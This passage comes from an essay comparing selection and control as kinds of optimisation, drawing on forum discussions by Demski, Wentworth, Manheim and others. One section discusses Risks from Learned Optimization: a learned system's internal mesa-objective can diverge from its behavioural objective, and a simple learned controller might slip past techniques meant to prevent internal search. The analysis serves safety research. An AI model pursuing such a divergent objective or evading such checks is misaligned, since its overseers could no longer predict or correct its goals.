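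A version with one variable shows what the random switching adds. Take the plant x' = x + u with the law u = −kx, and let the device draw the gain k at random from the eleven whole numbers between −5 and 5 whenever the deviation x is too large and not shrinking. Four of the eleven gains (2, 3, 4 and 5) make the deviation shrink, so the device needs 2.75 draws on average. If someone reverses the actuator, the deviation grows again and the device draws until it finds a gain between −5 and −2. A Nussbaum gain also handles a reversal, but it sweeps through gains in a fixed pattern instead of drawing them at random.

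The device keeps the first gain that works. If it draws 2, the deviation shrinks at rate 1, and the device never tries 5, which would shrink the deviation at rate 4. It sorts gains into acceptable and unacceptable but doesn't rank the acceptable ones. Its trials can also do damage. Under a gain of −5, the deviation grows at rate 6, so a trial that lasts a tenth of a unit of time multiplies the deviation by 1.8, and one that lasts a whole unit multiplies it by about 400.

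The two descriptions mostly stop conflicting when they are applied to different timescales. Within each setting the machine controls its magnets, and over a longer time it searches for a setting that lets it do so. This search still differs from a route planner's because it tests candidate settings on the physical system, and bad ones disturb that system. The setting it keeps is somewhat like a search's output, because an engineer could copy the successful gain into another machine.

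Random redrawing is hopelessly slow for large systems if every part has to come right at once, as Ashby's example of 1,000 parts shows. *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back* (2022) recalls a similar doubt among control theorists who explained learning by random reorganisation. They found it hard to see how so random a process could be efficient, and for twenty years they assumed that it would work. *E. coli* gives some reason to think it can. It also redraws at random, but it keeps a direction longer while things improve, so it uses gradual progress that a device with only fixed limits does not use.

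### Bandits

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has a limited number of turns on several slot machines with unknown odds. The problem resembles a search in that playing one machine does not affect the others, and no machine changes with use. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski nevertheless counts it as a control problem, because the gambler actually receives the good or bad result of every trial.

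For example, suppose the gambler chooses between two machines. Machine A pays 0.6 every time. Machine B pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, with equal probability. With one turn, the gambler should play A, because B pays only 0.5 on average. With two turns, the gambler should start with B and switch to A if B pays nothing. This gives 1.3 on average, against 1.2 for playing A twice. With ten turns, the same strategy gives 7.7 on average, against 6 for always playing A. Now suppose the gambler has only one turn that counts but may first test B once for free. The gambler should test B, because this raises the average from 0.6 to 0.8, even though the gambler shouldn't play B on a single turn without testing it.

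The third and fifth answers conflict. Trials don't change the later options, as in a search, but the only output is the accumulated winnings, as in control. The conflict comes from the system, since independent machines and payment on every turn are both part of the problem.

Changing the problem can gradually remove the conflict. Suppose a website shows each of two designs to 500 visitors, then uses the one that sold more for the next million. If the better design sells to 5% of visitors and the worse to 4%, the test loses about 5 sales, whereas choosing the wrong design afterwards would lose 10,000. The chosen design is now a separate output from the test, and the site can treat the test almost purely as selection. If only another 1,000 visitors will come, the wrong choice would lose just 10 sales, and the 5 lost during the test matter again.

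### Natural selection

Natural selection requires a population whose members vary, offspring that inherit some of the variation, and a struggle for existence in which some variants do better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains. If one bacterium in a million resists an antibiotic, and the resistant bacteria double in number relative to the others every generation, they will make up about half the population after 20 generations.

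Demski calls evolution "obviously a selection process", but concedes that it looks more like an online algorithm, in which every result counts as it runs. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* compared evolution with the features Demski had listed for selection. Evolution gets direct feedback on each organism, but it can produce only slight modifications of existing organisms. How good a variant is depends on what evolved before it, because earlier organisms make up much of its environment. Evolution also has no final output that matters more than the current population. Another commenter added that evolution has no map and can't go back, and concluded that it has most of the characteristics of control.

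The first commenter's third point means that evolution may never replace one variant with another. Suppose a variant has a fitness of 1.1 − 0.2p, where p is its share of the population, and its rival has a fitness of 1. If the variant starts out rare, it spreads until p reaches 0.5, where its advantage disappears and the two coexist. A search that returned only one candidate would have to discard one of them.

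These objections show that natural selection is an unusual search, but they don't establish that it is feedback control. A process can lack a final output and still have no sensor or law that turns measurements into actions. Reproduction changes what the next generation looks like, so results steer the process in the sense of the fourth question. But the next variants start from the survivors and differ from them in random ways, not in ways that correct for what the last generation lacked.

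The dispute depends mostly on where we draw the system's boundary. Evolution in the wild has no output and no way to return to an earlier population. In a laboratory, a biologist can freeze samples of a bacterial culture, thaw an old one if the newer ones do worse, and keep the strain that makes the best enzyme. The bacteria still mutate and compete, but the process that includes the biologist can return to earlier candidates and produces a result. Demski's label fits that larger process well. In the wild, some of the conflict between the two descriptions comes from the system itself, because variants change one another's prospects.

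A related dispute followed the essay *Optimisation*, which distinguishes behaviour shaped by selection from behaviour guided by predictions and classes gradient descent as selection. One reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates to accept or reject. Another replied that it selects among all the small steps it could take. By the first of the five questions, the objector is right about the basic method, because it doesn't try the other steps and, even on the second reader's account, ranks them only implicitly.

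### Bottle caps

One commenter on *Selection vs Control* said a bottle cap is arguably a proportional controller, because it pushes back in proportion to the pressure inside until it breaks. Demski had placed bottle caps below thermostats, since they have no meaningful sensors or actuators.

The commenter's proportion is weak evidence, because by Newton's third law anything pushes back exactly as hard as it is pushed, including the floor under a chair. A better version of the argument uses the cap's elasticity. *Proportional control* compares proportional controllers to a spring, whose force grows with the displacement and whose resting position shifts when the load changes. Suppose a fizzy drink pushes on a cap with 100 newtons, and the cap resists with 1,000 newtons for every millimetre it gives. The cap moves 0.1 millimetres and stops. Its force obeys u = −kx, and the 0.1 millimetres corresponds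 to a proportional controller's standing error.

This equation describes the forces correctly, but it doesn't show that the cap measures anything, as a feedback controller must. An engineer can disconnect a thermostat's sensor from the furnace or reverse the connection, and each change affects the room differently. The cap has no such connection, because its displacement and its force are two aspects of the same bent material. A thermostat also uses a faint signal to switch a furnace that has its own fuel supply, while the cap has no energy source.

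The conflict therefore comes from describing the systems at different levels. The cap and the controller obey the same equation at the level of forces, but their working parts have little in common. The cap also doesn't respond to leaks, even though people use it to prevent them. *Defining optimization* counts the cap as a difficult case because adding it greatly reduces the number of places where the water could end up, yet a capped bottle sitting still doesn't seem to optimise anything.

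A bottling line might be a better candidate for a feedback controller. If a machine tests each bottle for leaks and tightens the following caps harder when it finds a leak, the line measures a result, corrects for it, and so affects what it measures next. Widening the system's boundary to include the line therefore brings in a real feedback controller, but it controls how tightly the line seals new bottles and has no effect on a leaking bottle that someone has already taken home.

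## Deciding what the distinction should track

Two people can answer the five questions about natural selection the same way and still disagree about whether to call it a search, because each treats a different answer as decisive. Researchers have proposed several features that the distinction between selection and control should track. Some of these proposals only change which systems get which label, while others also change how we expect a system to behave when its task or surroundings change.

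### Demski's criteria

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski considers four candidates, one of which is the quality of the feedback. A classical search algorithm can evaluate any option perfectly, and its only difficulty is the number of options, whereas a missile's path can be evaluated only when it is too late to change it. If evaluation takes no resources, a program can check every option and output the best. As evaluation takes more resources, the program has to choose more carefully what to check. If it takes infinite resources, the program has to output one untested option, which Demski regards as pure control.

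He rejects this criterion because some searches have poor feedback and some controllers could have perfect feedback. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, estimates each slope from a small sample of the data, so its estimates are noisy. A chess program can't evaluate a move exactly without playing out every continuation, so it relies on rough scores for positions a few moves ahead. A thermostat with a flawless sensor is no closer to being a search than one with an inaccurate sensor.

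The distinction could also track whether trying one option changes the others. In a search, every option stays available, and examining one doesn't affect how good the rest are. Demski's counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, in which the machines never change but the gambler has to accept the result of every pull. Local search looks only at small changes to the current candidate, but Demski doesn't count it as a counterexample because the distant candidates are still available and the algorithm ignores them to save time.

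The criterion Demski likes best compares selection to offline algorithms and control to online ones. People judge an offline algorithm by its final result and an online algorithm by everything it does along the way. A company can train a network for millions of steps on its own computers before the network does anything useful, but it would hesitate to do this inside a live website, because gradient descent sometimes makes performance much worse before improving it. Online algorithms also have to cope with conditions that change while they run. Demski's counterexample is natural selection, which he counts as selection although it runs online.

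Natural selection is a weaker counterexample than the bandit. The gambler's best strategy changes when the trials start to count, so a criterion based only on whether the machines change omits something that affects what the gambler should do. The natural selection example depends on an intuition about which label fits, and someone who prefers the offline-online criterion could classify evolution in the wild as control.

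The offline-online criterion also classifies uses of an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself, so the same code is offline in the laboratory and online on the website. Demski thinks that people make mistakes by ignoring this. Reinforcement learning grew out of online problems, but researchers often use it offline to produce a policy they deploy later. Recognising this made him less surprised when black-box optimisation, which tries complete policies and uses only their scores, beat reinforcement learning on some problems.

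His remaining criterion is the difference between internal features and context. Calling something a selection process means that, internally, it tries and evaluates some of the options in a space, while calling it a controller describes how well it does in its surroundings, whatever happens inside. The same thing can therefore be both, just as an object can be made of wood and also float.

### Two kinds of analysis

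This led Demski to suggest that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis instead of two kinds of object. Suppose a chess program's scoring rule overvalues a queen that is about to be trapped. The program works perfectly if we analyse it from the inside, as selection, because it returns the move with the highest score, but it fails if we analyse it from the outside, as control, because it loses the game. Researchers already look at training algorithms from the outside when they measure how well the resulting network performs on new data. Demski ended by admitting he was probably still confused about the issue. His short description for the forum's *Selection vs Control* tag, last edited in 2021, mentions "several analogous-but-distinct concepts" without specifying two.

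On Demski's account, the distinction reflects a difference between the objects even if an investigator can apply either analysis to anything, because she doesn't choose what the analysis finds. When she analyses a chess program from the inside, she finds the moves it considers and their scores, but with a thermostat she has to postulate what its plans would look like if it had any.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper Demski was answering, distinguishes a trained system's mesa-objective, which its internal search uses, from its behavioural objective, which it appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. One of the paper's authors endorsed the suggestion in a reply, and thought that the mesa-objective roughly belongs to the selection analysis and the behavioural objective to the control analysis.

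The author also explained that the paper had concentrated on selectors because a selector given a very unfamiliar input will still return something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The author had little confidence in this argument, since a system might behave coherently across many conditions without selecting anything. A purely behavioural distinction would be more useful, because behaviour causes the damage, but the paper's authors had not managed to find one.

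Demski agreed that the argument was plausible but uncertain. He pointed out that a learned controller could resemble his missile, which steers towards an explicit target by a formula. Such a controller might be quite simple. Techniques that prevent internal search by limiting computation wouldn't rule it out, because it would use little computation.

The reversed furnace shows that the author's expectation needs a qualification. The Neurothermostat froze the room when nobody had corrected its model, whereas a controller with a Nussbaum gain recovers from a reversal without comparing anything. If a selector's search works, its output scores well on its objective almost by definition. Whether its behaviour makes sense in unfamiliar conditions depends on how well its model fits them.

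### Searching a map or the territory

Demski noted that a search inside a controller can do only as well as its model allows, but people ultimately judge the controller by what happens in the world. For such systems, he called the distinction between selection and control a distinction between map and territory. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that map versus territory is usually the right distinction more generally. Search in the map optimises over things in a model, as a route planner does. Search in the territory optimises over things in the world, and Wentworth's examples include thermostats, heat-seeking missiles and water flowing downhill.

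His main example is a pile of rocks from which someone wants the heaviest rock that doesn't exceed a reference weight. Suppose the reference weighs 500 grams and the rocks, in order, weigh 420, 510, 480, 495 and 300 grams. With a balance that only shows which of two objects is heavier, the searcher compares each rock with the reference and discards the rock if it is heavier. Otherwise she compares it with the best rock so far and keeps the heavier one. After eight comparisons she is holding the 495-gram rock. Alternatively, she can weigh everything on a scale, type the numbers into a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on them, but then she has to go back to the pile and find the right rock.

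She can make the spreadsheet before she knows the task, and use it later for tasks that nobody had thought of when she made it. If someone asks for two rocks that weigh 900 grams together, she can find 420 and 480 without touching the pile. Wentworth compares a map to a capital investment because it takes work to make but can be used many times. The balance leaves less room for error because it never uses a weight in grams. If the scale misreads the 510-gram rock as 498, the spreadsheet returns a rock that is too heavy.

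Wentworth prefers his distinction because he thinks counterfactuals exist only in models. Demski's selectors have an explicit space of options, but Wentworth argues that a well-defined search space exists only on a map. Evolution, for example, tries only a tiny part of the space of DNA sequences, and biologists imagine the rest.

But the rock pile also shows that his distinction isn't the same as Demski's. The woman with the balance examines candidates, evaluates them and keeps one, so she is selecting by the definition used here, although she has no map. Wentworth accepts that an algorithm can run in either place. The two distinctions are therefore independent, and all four combinations occur:

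| | On a model or numbers in memory | On things in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Compares candidates and returns one | Route planner | Choosing a rock with a balance |
| Corrects a measured error | Square-root program | Thermostat |

*Control vs Selection* gives an example similar to the balance, an imaginary device that can teleport someone to any point in space and back. The essay calls finding a target with this device selection. The traveller visits real places, but this is still selection because a visit to the wrong place commits the traveller to nothing. The essay adds that "selection", in another sense, suggests that much of the work happens in the optimiser's mind. Wentworth's distinction captures only this second sense.

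A commenter on Wentworth's essay doubted that the distinction was real, because maps are physical too. The spreadsheet is a pattern in a computer, and its numbers carry information about the rocks just as the balance does. Only the location of the information differs. Another commenter replied that Wentworth was asking a practical question about when to collect information in advance and when to get it afresh each time. This is a good reply, because the 900-gram task is easier with a spreadsheet whether or not maps differ in kind from other physical things.

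The suggestion that the difference is one of degree is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone uses a balance to lay out 1,000 rocks in order of weight, which takes about 9,000 comparisons. For each new reference weight, she then needs only about ten comparisons instead of up to 1,999. The row now works like an index, although nobody has written anything down. Other systems use both methods. A missile may fly to the right area by satellite navigation and then find its target with its own sensors, and a walker may keep checking both a phone and the street. So it makes sense to ask how much a system relies on stored information, and for which tasks, but there may be no answer to whether it searches a map.

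A map's usefulness also depends on what its maker put in it. A spreadsheet of rock weights is no help if the next task is to find the most beautiful rock.

### The price of a trial

David Manheim, who has written a series of essays on Demski's distinction, replied to Wentworth that he was overlooking the resources each sample requires. Manheim thinks most optimisation goes back and forth between the model and the world. To design a rocket, engineers simulate thousands of versions, build one, test it, correct the simulation and repeat. In *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (Manheim, 2019), he uses gradient descent to show that the same method can require different amounts of resources. An engineer can calculate the slope from equations, or build many rockets, each slightly different in one dimension, launch them all and estimate the slope from the results. Manheim places gradient descent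 between selection and control because it moves through the space step by step, but says that it is still selection in almost all actual applications.

He also adds a third category, direct solution, for solving problems without examining candidates. The algebraic solver that finds where a slope is zero belongs here, so it doesn't have to count as a strange kind of search or controller.

For Manheim, the defining feature of pure control is that a system can't sample a point without going there, and may not be able to get back. He expects this to affect how systems fail. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), he and Scott Garrabrant had already classified the ways optimising a measure can backfire. The paper starts from the observation that people can optimise a metric so hard that further optimisation does no good or does harm.

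One variant comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. Suppose the real quality of rocket designs and the errors in a simulation are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-looking of 10 designs will score about 2.2 points above average in the simulation but will really be only about 1.1 points better. With 100 designs, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8. Testing more designs therefore produces a better winner but also widens the gap between its score and its real quality. Manheim considers this kind of failure especially troublesome for selection. In control, he worries more about actions that disrupt the causal relationships a model relies on. His example is someone who moves a cup to catch more water and smashes it against a wall. Selection can fail this way too, for instance if test launches leave so much debris in orbit that later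 launches collide with it.

Demski at first objected that these categories apply almost only to selection. A selection process uses a score, which can be compared with what its designers wanted. An observer infers a controller's goal from its behaviour, so there seems to be no separate proxy to compare with the goal. Demski soon withdrew the claim that the categories shouldn't apply to controllers, though he still thought applying them was more complicated. The thermostat next to the new ovens supports the withdrawal, because its sensor reading is a proxy for the warmth of the house even though nothing in the device is searching. Distinguishing the proxy from the goal does depend on knowing what the owner wanted.

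In the replies to Manheim's essay, John Maxwell warned that a particular technique may lack the flaws expected of its category and may have other, unexpected ones. He suggested using such categories to brainstorm possible flaws. Demski agreed that the categories are very limited and should mainly serve to raise concerns.

### Internal search and external optimisation

A reviewer of *Selection vs Control* proposed dropping Demski's notion of control and instead distinguishing internal from external optimisation. Internal optimisation is search inside a system. External optimisation, a notion from Flint, is a system's tendency to move towards a small target set and recover from disturbances. A thermostat optimises externally but not internally. The reviewer claimed that no system optimises internally without also optimising externally, so internal optimisation is a subset of external optimisation.

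The planner whose map still shows a demolished bridge illustrates the objection to this claim. The reviewer answered that if the search converges, the program's variables reliably end up in the target set. Whether that target also constrains anything outside the computer is a separate question. The objector said he had meant this by redrawing the system's boundary, and he did not dispute it.

So the two agree on every fact about the planner. The subset claim is true for convergent searches if the boundary encloses only the program, and false if it must also include the traveller. It is a mistake to prove the claim with the small boundary and then apply it with the large one, for example by inferring that a machine will reliably achieve its goals in the world because it runs a search internally.

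The reviewer had a different worry about external optimisation: how much smaller does the target set have to be? Suppose a system has a million equally likely states and always ends up in one of 999,999 of them. By Yudkowsky's measure, avoiding that one state amounts to about 0.0000014 bits of optimisation. The reviewer wondered whether to measure power by the ratio of the two sets' sizes. External optimisation would then be a matter of degree as well, and a system could search very hard internally while achieving almost no external optimisation.

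### Whether the difference lies in the observer

Some readers of Demski's essay thought that the distinction mostly reflects how one chooses to view a system. One suggested that a process looks like search to a person who imagines analysing a fixed external world, and like control to a person who imagines changing that world by acting. On this view, one can equally well describe a guided missile as selecting a path from a space of paths. Another reader applied the idea to trained networks, where no labels mark certain neurons as a planning algorithm and the same neurons may fit several useful descriptions. This reader would ask when treating a network as a planner reliably predicts its behaviour, rather than when the network becomes one.

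Both readers appealed to the idea of a stance, and others connected it with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. A commenter on Wentworth's essay recalled Dennett's view that even a thermostat has something like a goal, though a very abstract one. On this view, the thermostat has two states and one action, and it tries to be in one of the states. If someone connects it to another room, a tub of water or a car's engine, it will regulate the temperature, water level or speed in the same way. The commenter concluded that a thermostat searches a map from which almost everything is missing. But the thermostat doesn't search this very poor map, because a map with room for only one reading can't hold two alternatives to compare.

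The stance view would be right about a system if the two descriptions always gave the same predictions. Testing this requires a change for which their predictions differ. Suppose a homeowner installs an electric heater that is cheaper to run than the furnace and connects it to the heating controller. An ordinary thermostat won't switch to the new heater, because its rule operates only the furnace switch. An observer who describes the thermostat as selecting the cheapest way to warm the house will therefore predict its behavior wrongly. A planner will start using the heater if its list of actions and prices includes it.

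A defender of the stance view can reply that the observer adopted the wrong stance towards the thermostat. This reply is reasonable, since Dennett's test is whether a stance predicts, but it implies that the device, not the observer, determines which stance succeeds. Interventions challenge the view more strongly. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections through which two directions competed in their Sokoban network, both routes stayed active. The claim that those connections selected the route explains this result better than any stance towards the intact network does.

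The second reader's point about labels still holds. A network can have some parts of a search and lack others, and then the useful question is which of the search description's predictions are correct.

### Targets, identities and gaps

In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo describes selection as picking a target and control as pursuing it, so a missile needs a target before it can steer, and a dancer has to choose a piece before practising it. Ngo connects this with a proposal to think of goals as goal-models, which are like world-models except that they represent how someone wants the world to be. Economists usually represent goals by utility functions, which assign a number to every possible state of the world, typically based on simple features such as how much people consume. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". An architect with a vision of a cathedral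 knows how its parts should fit together and can tell which change would bring the design closer to the ideal, but she may have no useful answer if asked whether a 30% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 50% chance of another.

A goal-model therefore works best for someone already close to the goal. To explain how people choose among distant plans, Ngo relies on the outer control loop that maintains a person's identity. In the discussion, a reader asked where identities come from and what makes one preferable to another. The answer was that people prefer identities that fit their earlier ones, and that the earliest grew out of whatever brought neurochemical rewards. This makes the claim about the outermost loop less secure, because if rewards determined which of a child's early attempts at an identity lasted, something like selection may have come before the control loop.

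Another reader mentioned decision transformers as a working example of acting on a goal without a utility function. A decision transformer learns to predict what players do in recorded games. To make it play, someone tells it to assume that the player eventually wins, and it predicts the player's next move. This can work well, but it can also favor a move that is less likely to win. Suppose players in the records choose move A 20% of the time and win 60% of those games, and choose move B 80% of the time and win 50% of those games. B accounts for 0.40/(0.40 + 0.12), or about 77%, of the games they won, so the system usually plays B, although A is better. It acts on a desired outcome without scoring moves by their results or measuring how far it is from winning. Having a goal-model in this sense doesn't settle whether a system selects or controls.

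The most direct challenge to Ngo came from a reader who thought his examples of selection were really control. A student who compares careers, for instance, will get to pursue only one. According to this reader, selection and control differ in the size of the gap a world-model has to bridge. If a dancer learns six dances and performs them all for a coach, who picks the best, the only gap is between the coach's taste and that of the competition's judges. If the dancer chooses one dance before learning any, she also has to predict how well she will perform it, which makes the choice more like control.

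This conflicts with Wentworth's account. He associates search in the map with selection, and comparing careers in one's head is a clear example of such search, but the gap account classes the comparison as control. Both sides can still agree that the student compares several careers, tries one and may have misjudged them all.

### One heating controller under each account

The accounts classify the Neurothermostat differently, but the differences in what they predict are smaller than the differences in what they call it:

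| What the distinction tracks | How it classifies the Neurothermostat | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Offline or online use | Control, because the occupants feel every result | Experiments with the furnace cost someone comfort |
| Kind of analysis | Both, depending on the question | A plan can score well while the room stays cold |
| Map or territory | Search in a map | It can take on new tasks quickly, but fails where the map is wrong |
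| Price of a trial | Selection in the computer, control of the furnace | Bad plans are harmless until it carries one out |
| Internal or external | Internal search; external optimisation if the model is good enough | Nothing definite about the room without checking the model |
| Observer's stance | Whatever description predicts it best | Nothing until someone chooses a description |
| Targets and pursuit | Selection of plans within a control loop | It corrects the temperature but never questions the target |
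| Size of the gap | More like selection the more often it measures | Errors grow with the time between measurements |

The frequent measurement in the last row is also what makes the Neurothermostat a feedback controller by the definition used here, which can look like a contradiction. If ten minutes of heating added only 1 degree, instead of the 1.3 degrees in the model, and the device followed a two-hour plan to heat in every other ten-minute period without measuring again, the room would end up about 1.5 degrees colder than predicted. Because the device measures and plans again every ten minutes, this error makes the room at most about 0.3 degrees colder than predicted by the time each new plan starts. Someone who tracks the gap would say that frequent measurement makes the device more like a selector, and an engineer would say that it adds feedback. Both expect the same temperatures,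 so they disagree only about words.

The disagreement about unfamiliar conditions is partly real. If selectors behave more coherently just because they are selectors, the Neurothermostat should do better than an ordinary thermostat after any surprising change. If the advantage comes from an accurate map, the Neurothermostat should do better when the price of gas doubles and someone enters the new price, but not when someone reverses the furnace without updating the map. Both devices froze the room when the furnace was reversed, which favours the map explanation.

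One of the reviewers of *Selection vs Control* doubted that the distinction lets anyone infer behaviour from structure, since a robot built on one strategy can in principle emulate a robot built on the other. The reviewer found the distinction more useful for widening expectations than for narrowing them. The objection holds when memory and preparation are unlimited. A printed table could reproduce every decision of the Neurothermostat, but someone would have to compute new entries for every new gas price.
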